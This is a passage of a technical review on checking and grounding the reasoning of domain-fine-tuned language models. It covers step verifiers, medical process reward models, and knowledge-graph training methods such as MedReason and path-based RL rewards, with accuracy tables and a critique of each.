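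| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Science questions (%) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 47.9 | 56.0 | 2 |
| Vote among 25 chains | 56.2 | 63.4 | 45 |
| Vote among 25 chains, weighted by V | 59.4 | 67.0 | 253 |
| Beam search on V | 46.0 | 44.8 | 339 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, α = 10 | 63.1 | 70.3 | 290 |

Guidance makes the chains more alike, but Fadeeva and colleagues' method does so less than beam search. They measured diversity on 100 problems from the MATH collection, as one minus the average overlap in wording between chains for the same problem. Independent chains had a diversity of 0.49, and at least one chain was right for 80 of the problems. With their method at α = 5, diversity was lower, at 0.28, but at least one chain was right for 85 problems. With beam search on V, the figures were 0.15 and 78. So guidance can reduce variety and still make a correct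 chain more likely, provided that it leaves enough different attempts.

A high α makes the method less random than it sounds. A good step with V = 0.9 and Q = 0.8 has a 72% chance of acceptance when α is 1, but only about 4% when α is 10. In the experiments with α = 10, the software rejected all five proposals at about two-thirds of the steps, so it mostly chose the next step from a short list. Average accuracy was similar whether step scores were combined by taking their product (63.1%), the lowest score (61.7%) or their average (63.3%).

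A verifier can lower accuracy when it is used outside the subject it was trained on. On the science questions, beam search guided by a verifier trained on maths lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 44.8%. One question asked whether "pink" would be on a dictionary page running from "parrot" to "property". Plain voting gave the right answer, yes. The guided method answered no because the verifier gave higher scores to chains in which the model looked for a link between the words' meanings.

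### Medical verifiers

Few clinical steps can be turned into equations or grid puzzles, so medical verifiers are usually language models. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 general and medical models, as well as dedicated verifiers, on 6,500 reasoning chains containing 14 kinds of deliberate error. The errors include wrong facts, contradictions, missing safety checks and invented test results. In one chain, step 5 contains an invented blood test result and later steps rely on it, but the diagnosis is still right.

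The researchers' main score averages how well a verifier identifies faulty steps and how well it identifies correct ones. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored 75.4%, the best result without special training. The researchers' own verifier, a Qwen3-8B model trained on similar chains, scored 86.6%. In chains with errors, it caught 75.7% of the faulty steps and accepted 95.2% of the correct ones. It wrongly flagged a step in only 2.0% of the error-free chains.

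Specialised medical models were poor verifiers. Meditron3-8B caught 9.7% of the faulty steps, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B caught 39.9%. Med-PRM, an earlier medical process reward model, caught 83.8% but flagged so many correct steps that it scored only 56.1%. Medical knowledge evidently isn't enough for a model to reliably find errors in reasoning it didn't produce.

Zheng and colleagues also used their verifier to help other models answer questions. One of these, a medically fine-tuned Llama model called UltraMedical, wrote 64 chains for each MedQA question. Weighting each chain's vote by its verifier score raised accuracy by 1.10 percentage points over ordinary voting, the largest gain among six combinations of model and test. In five of the six, picking only the highest-scoring chain was less accurate than ordinary voting.

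This directly tests step-level verification on a domain fine-tuned model, but it measures only the final answers. A vote among 64 explanations also does little to help a doctor who reads just one.

### Wrong facts and wrong inferences

Suppose a chain of reasoning states that sulfamethoxazole speeds up the enzyme CYP2C9, that this enzyme breaks down warfarin, and that warfarin levels will therefore fall. The inference is valid, but the first premise is false. A verifier that can check logic but has no knowledge of pharmacology could pass the whole chain. If the chain instead stated correctly that sulfamethoxazole slows the enzyme, but still concluded that warfarin levels would fall, the same verifier could catch the mistake because the necessary premises are written down. Clinical chains often leave such premises out, and then a verifier without domain knowledge can't judge the inference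 either.

Verifiers trained on maths miss most clinical errors. The best one Zheng and colleagues tested caught 31.7% of the faulty steps. Their medical verifier, trained without maths labels, caught 53.1% of the errors in a maths test. Part of the difference may be because Qwen3-8B had probably learned a lot of maths before its medical training.

Even the medical verifier detected some errors much more reliably than others. It caught 97.5% of altered numbers, but only 67.2% of wrong medical facts, 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of deleted steps that later steps needed. A missing step is probably hard to notice because every remaining statement can be true. This error also resembles the fault suspected in fine-tuned models, which is stating facts without connecting them. Adding training examples of this error raised detection by 7.4 points, but also raised false alarms on sound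 chains by 1.3 points.

A single plus or minus on a step also doesn't show whether the fact or the inference is wrong, so a verifier would need to judge the two separately. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reliable medical checking must draw on authoritative clinical evidence. A knowledge graph is another possible source, but both help mainly with checking the facts.

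### Law and finance

Chu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Domaino1s*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 2,000 worked examples for law and another 2,000 for predicting share prices. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning in both sets. As the trained model writes each step, the software measures the model's perplexity on it. The model rewrites any step with a perplexity of 1.1 or more, and if no attempt falls below 1.1, the software keeps the one with the lowest perplexity.

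Chu and colleagues' tree search has no independent verifier. A perplexity of 1.1 means the model gave its tokens an average probability of about 91%, so the search favours steps the model is confident about. It can pass a fluent false statement and reject a correct one that mentions a rare drug or statute. In a medical model, it might make the reasoning smoother by removing the detail that fine-tuning was meant to add.

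Across nine sets of legal questions, average accuracy rose from 73.9% for the original model to 77.1% after fine-tuning and 78.3% after adding the search, so most of the gain came from fine-tuning. On share prices, the full system was right 52.0% of the time and the original model 51.2%, both close to guessing.

The researchers also removed essential conditions from some legal questions. Law-Chat, another legal model, still gave the expected answer to 26.2% of them. Domaino1s did so for only 3.6% because it usually declined to answer. A lower rate is better here, and it suggests that its answers depend on the facts in the question.

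Chu and colleagues introduced PROOF-Score to assess explanations. GPT-4o rates each answer from 1 to 7 on its reasoning (completeness and coherence), its safety in the field and its factual accuracy, and the score is the average of the three ratings. Domaino1s scored 6.68 on law, compared with 3.43 for the original model. OpenO1-Qwen, a general reasoning model, scored 6.59, so most of the improvement may come just from writing out the reasoning. GPT-4o also wrote the training examples, and it may give higher ratings to explanations that resemble its own.

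PROOF-Score could also miss the suspected trade-off. If fine-tuning raised the factual accuracy rating from 5 to 7 and lowered the reasoning rating from 7 to 5, the average would stay the same.

### Verifiers fail too

In *SelfCheck-Eval*, Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) trained several models on maths solutions labelled step by step, then tested them on 998 solutions that GPT-4o wrote for problems from an American maths competition. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K, flagged every faulty solution but recognised none of the correct ones as correct.

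Its score for detecting faulty solutions was 0.93 out of 1, but a program that flagged every solution would get the same score, because 861 of the 998 were faulty. Such a verifier would be useless as a filter because it would reject every solution. Used as a reward, it would not train the model to favor good steps over bad ones.

The result may not apply to all process reward models. With labels from a different collection, the same Qwen model recognised 72% of the correct solutions but caught only 14% of the faulty ones. The test also labels whole solutions, while these models had learned to judge steps. Zheng and colleagues' verifier accepted most correct steps and caught most faulty ones, but it had an advantage because its test was built in the same way as its training data. The errors in that test were also planted, and a fine-tuned model's own mistakes may look different.

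A hospital would therefore have to test a verifier on reasoning chains from its own model, and report what share of faulty steps the verifier catches and what share of correct steps it accepts. In Zheng and colleagues' test, QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, caught 85.7% of the faulty steps but accepted only 15.9% of the correct ones.

### What checking costs

A large verifier can require more computation than the model it checks. In Fadeeva and colleagues' experiments, voting among 25 chains took about 45 trillion operations per maths problem, and weighting the votes with the verifier raised this to 253 trillion. SymStep's checking program requires almost no computation, but the method calls the model about seven times per puzzle instead of once. The search in Domaino1s adds less computation. On one set of legal questions, it increased the average time per answer from 8.4 to 15.2 seconds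 and raised accuracy from 86.7% to 89.1%.

Checking each step also takes expert work. Zheng and colleagues had 86 physicians review nearly 15,000 candidate questions and their reasoning chains. Without that review, the share of faulty steps the verifier caught fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the share of sound chains in which it raised a false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6%. Even physicians don't always agree on which steps are wrong. Two who independently labelled the same sample agreed on 84.7% of steps.

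### Has verification restored lost coherence?

None of these studies shows that verification restores coherence lost through domain fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues come closest, because ordinary SFT lowered their model's maths score by 3.6 points, while SFT with programs raised it by 17. But they trained on general problems and measured accuracy rather than coherence, and the programs helped with calculation as well as logic. Zheng and colleagues used a medically fine-tuned model, but they didn't compare the coherence of its reasoning chains with that of the general model it came from.

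A proper test would compare a general model, the same model after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model with a verifier. Specialists would have to judge whether the reasoning is coherent, because selecting steps with high verifier scores raises those scores even when the reasoning doesn't improve.

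## Does training on knowledge graphs keep the steps connected?

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between entities. Links that share an entity form a path, such as

sulfamethoxazole → inhibits → CYP2C9 → breaks down → warfarin

This path includes the enzyme, which a reasoning chain needs in order to get from the antibiotic to a rise in warfarin. Zheng and colleagues' verifier caught only about half of the deleted steps in medical chains, so it would help if training taught a model not to leave them out. Developers can use the path in training in three ways:

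1. A language model turns the path into a written example, such as "Sulfamethoxazole inhibits the enzyme that breaks down warfarin, so warfarin accumulates." SFT then trains the model on it.
2. The training loss penalises the model for accepting both links while denying that sulfamethoxazole raises warfarin levels.
3. In RL, the model earns a higher reward if the chain it writes agrees with the path.

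In all three cases, the trained model then answers questions without the graph.

### Examples written along a path

Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MedReason*, used the first method. They collected about 55,000 questions and answers from seven medical datasets and looked for paths in PrimeKG, an existing medical knowledge graph. The procedure for each question has five steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the medical entities in the question and in the correct answer.
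2. The software matches each one to an entity in the graph. It takes an exact match if it finds one, and otherwise the most similar name if the similarity is above 0.85. Failing that, GPT-4o chooses from the closest candidates.
3. The software finds the shortest paths from each question entity to each answer entity, and GPT-4o keeps the three most relevant for each pair.
4. GPT-4o writes a reasoning chain from the question, the correct answer and the paths.
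5. GPT-4o tries to answer the question from the chain alone. If it gets the answer wrong, the researchers discard the chain.

In one example, a patient with difficulty walking and swelling of both optic discs is diagnosed with medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. The path from "difficulty walking" to the tumour goes through ataxia, a loss of coordination. The graph has no entry for the swelling, so the software uses the vaguer entry "Abnormality of the optic disc".

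The researchers excluded about 10,000 questions because the question or answer contained no entity, such as when the answer was a number. The final check removed about 12,000 more, leaving 32,682 chains. The table shows average accuracy before and after SFT on these chains. For two models, the researchers also tried SFT on the Huatuo project's chains, which GPT-4o wrote without a graph.

| Model | Tests | Before (%) | SFT on Huatuo (%) | SFT on MedReason (%) |
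|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | All | 45.8 | 49.9 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | All | 36.1 | 42.1 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-8B | Difficult clinical | 25.5 | not tested | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-8B | Common medical | 58.0 | not tested | 61.5 |
| Medical-CoT-8B | Difficult clinical | 25.4 | not tested | 30.6 |
| Medical-CoT-8B | Common medical | 52.1 | not tested | 57.4 |

The best model, MedReason-8B, started from a Huatuo model already trained with RL. Further SFT on MedReason raised its average over six tests from 55.9% to 57.3%.

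The gains over the base models are large, but the graph may not account for most of them. MedReason's lead over the Huatuo data is only 1.3 points for Llama and 2.6 for Mistral, and the two datasets differ in questions and size. In Thapa and colleagues' tests, Llama also did slightly worse after SFT on MedReason than when prompted to reason first, and a wrong first guess easily misled the fine-tuned model.

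The final check does little to test the logic, though it raised Llama's average by 1.1 points, which shows that it removes some poor examples. GPT-4o has the correct answer when it writes the chain, so a chain of unconnected facts can pass if its last sentence gives that answer. Having the answer doesn't reliably improve the reasoning either. When Ling, Liu and colleagues gave four models the correct answers to school maths problems, the quality scores of the models' written reasoning fell slightly (*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, 2026).

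Doctors from seven specialties compared MedReason chains with Huatuo chains and chose the one they found more accurate and easier to understand. Doctors in every specialty preferred MedReason, and the gastroenterologists chose it every time. Each choice covered both accuracy and clarity, so the results don't separate the two. The doctors also judged the training examples, not the chains that the fine-tuned models wrote.

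### Grounding in Wikipedia instead

Researchers can isolate the effect of the source material by having the same model write chains for the same questions with and without it. Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025) did this with medical articles from Wikipedia in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*. For each question, they retrieved the five most similar passages, which Qwen3-32B condensed before writing a chain leading to the correct answer. Wikipedia passages have no labelled relations, so they ground a chain more loosely than a graph path does.

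They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in English, Italian and Spanish:

| Training examples | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 51.6 |
| Chains written without Wikipedia | 54.3 |
| Chains written with Wikipedia | 56.7 |
| Chains written with Wikipedia, all three languages together | 57.6 |

The written reasoning added 2.7 points. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute another 3.3 points to Wikipedia, but that figure includes the benefit of training on all three languages together. Wikipedia alone added 2.4 points.

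In their comparison, these chains also improved accuracy more than MedReason's did, both in English and in the other languages. This suggests that training can improve accuracy without labelled relations. It doesn't show that Wikipedia is a better source than a graph, because different models wrote the two sets of chains and the number of examples differed.

The study also had eleven doctors review 75 chains, one doctor per chain, checking separately for overlooked information in the question, medical errors and logical errors. The main weakness was medical knowledge, and many apparent lapses in reasoning came from failing to combine details of the patient's case. The doctors didn't review chains from the original model, so it isn't clear whether the training made the logic better or worse.

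### A penalty for breaking a rule

The second method is older and more mathematical. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) trained models called LoCo-LMs with a semantic loss, which penalizes answers that break a logical rule.

Take two yes-or-no questions: does sulfamethoxazole inhibit CYP2C9 (A), and does it raise warfarin levels (B)? Because CYP2C9 breaks down warfarin, the rule is "if A, then B". The software reads off a and b, the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" for A and B. The semantic loss is

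L = −log Σ_z Πⱼ P(zⱼ)

where the sum covers every combination z of answers that obeys the rule, and P(zⱼ) is the probability the model gives to the jth answer in that combination. Three combinations obey "if A, then B": yes to both, no to both, and yes to B alone. So

L = −log[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = −log[1 − a(1 − b)]

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the model will probably answer "yes" to the premise and "no" to the conclusion, and the loss is 0.99. Raising b to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.09. But lowering a to 0.1 instead cuts it to 0.07, so the model could satisfy the rule by forgetting a true fact. To prevent this, the researchers add the known fact to the rule. Only "yes" to both questions is then acceptable, and the loss becomes −log(ab). This loss starts at 1.31, rises to 3.51 if a falls to 0.1, and falls to 0.21 if b rises to 0.9.

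The experiment trained and tested a model with 770 million weights on everyday facts, such as whether a daffodil is a flower and whether it is mortal. The training facts covered seven entities, and the test covered 85. Consistency is the share of rules that the model's answers satisfy, counting only rules whose premise is true according to those answers. F1 measures how well the model identifies true facts, with 1 as a perfect score.

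| Method | Consistency | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ConCoRD, a logic solver that corrects the answers | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary SFT on the premises | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Semantic loss on the premises and rules | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Ordinary SFT did so badly because about 90% of the training facts were false and the model learned to answer "no" to almost everything, so it is a weak comparison. When training included 5% of all the facts, including some conclusions, the semantic loss still gave higher consistency than ordinary SFT (0.92 versus 0.82). With 75% of the facts, both methods reached 0.98, and ordinary SFT had a slightly higher F1. The semantic loss seems most useful when a developer has good rules but few examples.

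These results measure whether a model's answers to separate questions fit together. The model wrote no reasoning, so it might answer both warfarin questions correctly and still leave out the enzyme when explaining the risk to a doctor.

### Rewards for following a path

RL can act on the written chain itself. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, trained Qwen3-14B on questions that a language model had written from paths in a medical graph. They used SFT on 19,660 questions and then RL on 5,000 more. Leaving aside a penalty for repetition, the reward is

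R = s + min(1.2c + 0.3h, 1.5)

The answer score s is 0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The number c is the share of the path's entities that the chain mentions, and h is 1 if the chain mentions at least two of them and 0 otherwise.

In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, Stephen and Jha (2026) changed this reward for a model trained on a neuroscience textbook. The model receives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It receives the path reward, which is at most 0.8, only if its answer is correct.

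Both rewards count names and ignore how the chain relates them. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Lung-R1*, include the relations in theirs, which they designed for diagnosing lung disease:

R = w₁D + w₂G + w₃P

D is the score for the diagnosis, scaled from 0 to 1. G is the share of the chain's medical claims that the graph supports, with half credit for partial support. P is the share of the chain's links that have the right type and direction. The fixed weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts.

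The table shows the three rewards for invented chains about warfarin, with the dose advice treated as the diagnosis and no penalties for length or repetition. The last column uses invented weights of 0.5 for D and 0.25 each for G and P.

| Chain | Dose advice | Kansal and Jha | Stephen and Jha | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9, which breaks down warfarin. | Lower | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.00 |
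| Sulfamethoxazole speeds up CYP2C9, which breaks down warfarin. | Lower | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.75 |
| Sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9, which breaks down warfarin. | Raise | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Some antibiotics are risky. | Lower | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

None of the three rewards checks whether the conclusion follows from the steps. The steps in the second chain imply a higher dose, so its advice doesn't follow from them, but the first two rewards still give it the full score. With these weights, Zeng and colleagues' reward deducts a quarter of the score, but only because the false link disagrees with the graph. The third chain has correct facts and the opposite conclusion. Kansal and Jha's reward still scores it higher than a correct answer that names nothing on the path. Stephen and Jha's version fixes this problem.

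Kansal and Jha trained their model on questions with paths of one to three links, then tested it on 3,675 questions with paths of two to five. SFT on all the training questions gave 75.95% accuracy, and SFT followed by RL gave 83.62%. The model trained with RL scored 7.5 points higher on four-link questions and 11.1 points higher on five-link ones. This is good evidence that it learned to combine facts over longer paths than those in its training.

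The path reward explains only part of that gain. In tests with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 70.86% after SFT. Adding RL that scored only the answer, with a heavy penalty for mistakes, raised it to 79.54%, and adding the path reward raised it further to 82.20%. With a milder answer score, adding the path reward lowered accuracy from 79.46% to 68.03%. The method's accuracy evidently depends on how the parts of the reward are balanced.

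In the neuroscience experiment, accuracy on questions of three to five links was 78.1% before training, 87.3% after SFT and 89.5% after RL. Accuracy dropped 1.95 points per extra link after SFT and 1.35 after RL. Stephen and Jha interpret the smaller drop as better chaining of facts, but with 1,000 questions of each length, the difference could easily be due to chance. They also didn't test RL without the path reward.

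In both studies, the test questions came from the same graph as the training questions, which favors a model that has learned to follow that graph. Lung-R1 was tested more realistically, on 300 patient records with doctors' diagnoses. On a score that covers the diagnosis but not the reasoning, its 14-billion-parameter version averaged 4.36 out of 5, and the best of the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 4.21.

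The sample reasoning chains are less impressive than the models' accuracy. Stephen and Jha present one as an example of a model following a path from interneurons, a type of nerve cell, through the cerebellum to voluntary movement, but the chain never mentions interneurons or the cerebellum. It mostly restates the correct option and rules out the others. One of Kansal and Jha's samples reaches the correct answer but contradicts itself along the way. It describes a 17-year-old patient as not yet of childbearing age, then calls contraception essential because the proposed drug can cause birth defects.

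### Merging several chains into one graph

A graph can also come from the model's own reasoning. Ling and colleagues' method, CRAFT, samples five reasoning chains for a question and removes steps whose vocabulary is unusual compared with the rest. A language model turns each chain into a graph, with steps as points and logical relations as links, and the software merges the five graphs. Each link's weight is its average score across the five chains, counting zero where the link is absent, and the software drops links with weights below 0.3. A link found in only one chain can't have a weight above 0.2, so it needs to appear in at least two to be kept. The model then writes a new chain by following the remaining steps in order.

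CRAFT had the highest accuracy in seven of eight comparisons on logic and competition maths. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, GPT-5.4-nano scored 44.1% with an ordinary chain of reasoning, 57.6% with voting and 63.2% with CRAFT. In a separate run, CRAFT scored 60.6% with five chains and 58.1% with one, so most of the improvement came from reorganising and rewriting the reasoning rather than from merging chains.

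The new chains also scored better on an automatic test for steps that contradict the problem, though the test doesn't cover contradictions between steps. Ling and colleagues point out that if several chains share the same mistake, merging can reinforce it. This is a serious limitation for a fine-tuned model, because its training may have taught it to repeat the same false fact or skip the same step in every chain. CRAFT doesn't change the model's weights, and the researchers didn't test it on professional questions.

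### Gaps and detours in the graph

Every link in a path can be valid while the path as a whole has little to do with the patient. The 17-year-old girl in the question has Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, and has trouble eating enough during chemotherapy. The reference path runs from her cancer through brain tumours, the drug hydroxycarbamide and pregnancy to oxandrolone, a steroid that builds muscle. She has no brain tumour, and the question doesn't mention hydroxycarbamide. A good explanation would leave both out, and Kansal and Jha's reward would score it lower for doing so.

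MedReason has a similar weakness because it selects for short paths, and the shortest connection between two entities isn't always the medical reason for the answer. GPT-4o removes irrelevant paths, but this filtering relies on the kind of judgement the graph was supposed to support.

Graphs are also incomplete. Zeng and colleagues' reward treats a true claim that is missing from the graph as unsupported, so it could teach a model to avoid recent findings or rare drugs. The neuroscience model's graph contains only what one textbook supports. Stephen and Jha found that this model often followed the wrong link from entities with many links, confused similar entities such as two types of receptor, or gave the right entities the wrong relation. A reward that counts names doesn't discourage this last mistake.

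Having a language model build the graph adds another source of error. In *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, Xie, Fang and Hu (2026) gave four models the same prompt and the same 9,978 abstracts about a type of cancer immunotherapy. Any two of the resulting graphs shared only 6% to 11% of their combined links. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the links in each graph appeared in none of the others.

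Experts nonetheless accepted 91.4% of a sample of 151 links as correct, so the models differed mainly in which facts they extracted. The paths available for training therefore depend heavily on the choice of model. One graph might contain the link from sulfamethoxazole to CYP2C9 and another the link from CYP2C9 to warfarin, and neither would contain the whole path.

Keeping only links that several models agree on makes the gaps worse. Of 95,981 distinct links, all four models found just 1,086. External databases supported 42.3% of the unanimous links that could be checked, compared with 37.7% of the best single model's links, and the margins of error overlap. Asking a language model to approve each link can also remove good ones. In Xie and colleagues' test, the model rejected 18 of the 48 links that experts had accepted. Stephen and Jha required two models to approve every link in their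 graph, so they may have lost true links too.

### Constraints in training and retrieval at answer time

A developer can instead leave the graph outside the model and look up the relevant part for each question. Facts are then easier to update, but the model depends on the lookup every time. *Relation-aware dynamic knowledge subgraph enhanced large language models* (Ma, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves a small graph for each option in a medical question and combines it with the model's internal representation of that option. With Llama 3 8B, the system answered 62.9% of MedQA questions correctly. It only scores the options and writes no reasoning, so it can't show whether a graph keeps reasoning steps connected.

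Another system retrieves knowledge graph paths relevant to a patient's notes and adds them to the prompt. In *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (2025), people who rated ChatGPT's explanations saw some improvement in its reasoning when it had the paths. This is closer to a test of coherence, but it used a general model given the paths in its prompt, not a model trained on the graph. According to the same study, a graph can also reflect the specialties and patients it came from, which affects whether the retrieved paths suit a particular case.

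Among the studies covered here, only the one by Calanzone and colleagues directly compares a constraint in training with a correction at answer time. The constraint in training gave higher consistency, 0.99 against 0.91, but the test covered only yes-or-no answers about everyday things. The published results for MedReason and the three graph-based rewards measure accuracy, diagnosis scores or the quality of the training examples. None of these studies had specialists check whether the steps in the model's reasoning chains follow from one another more often after training than before.
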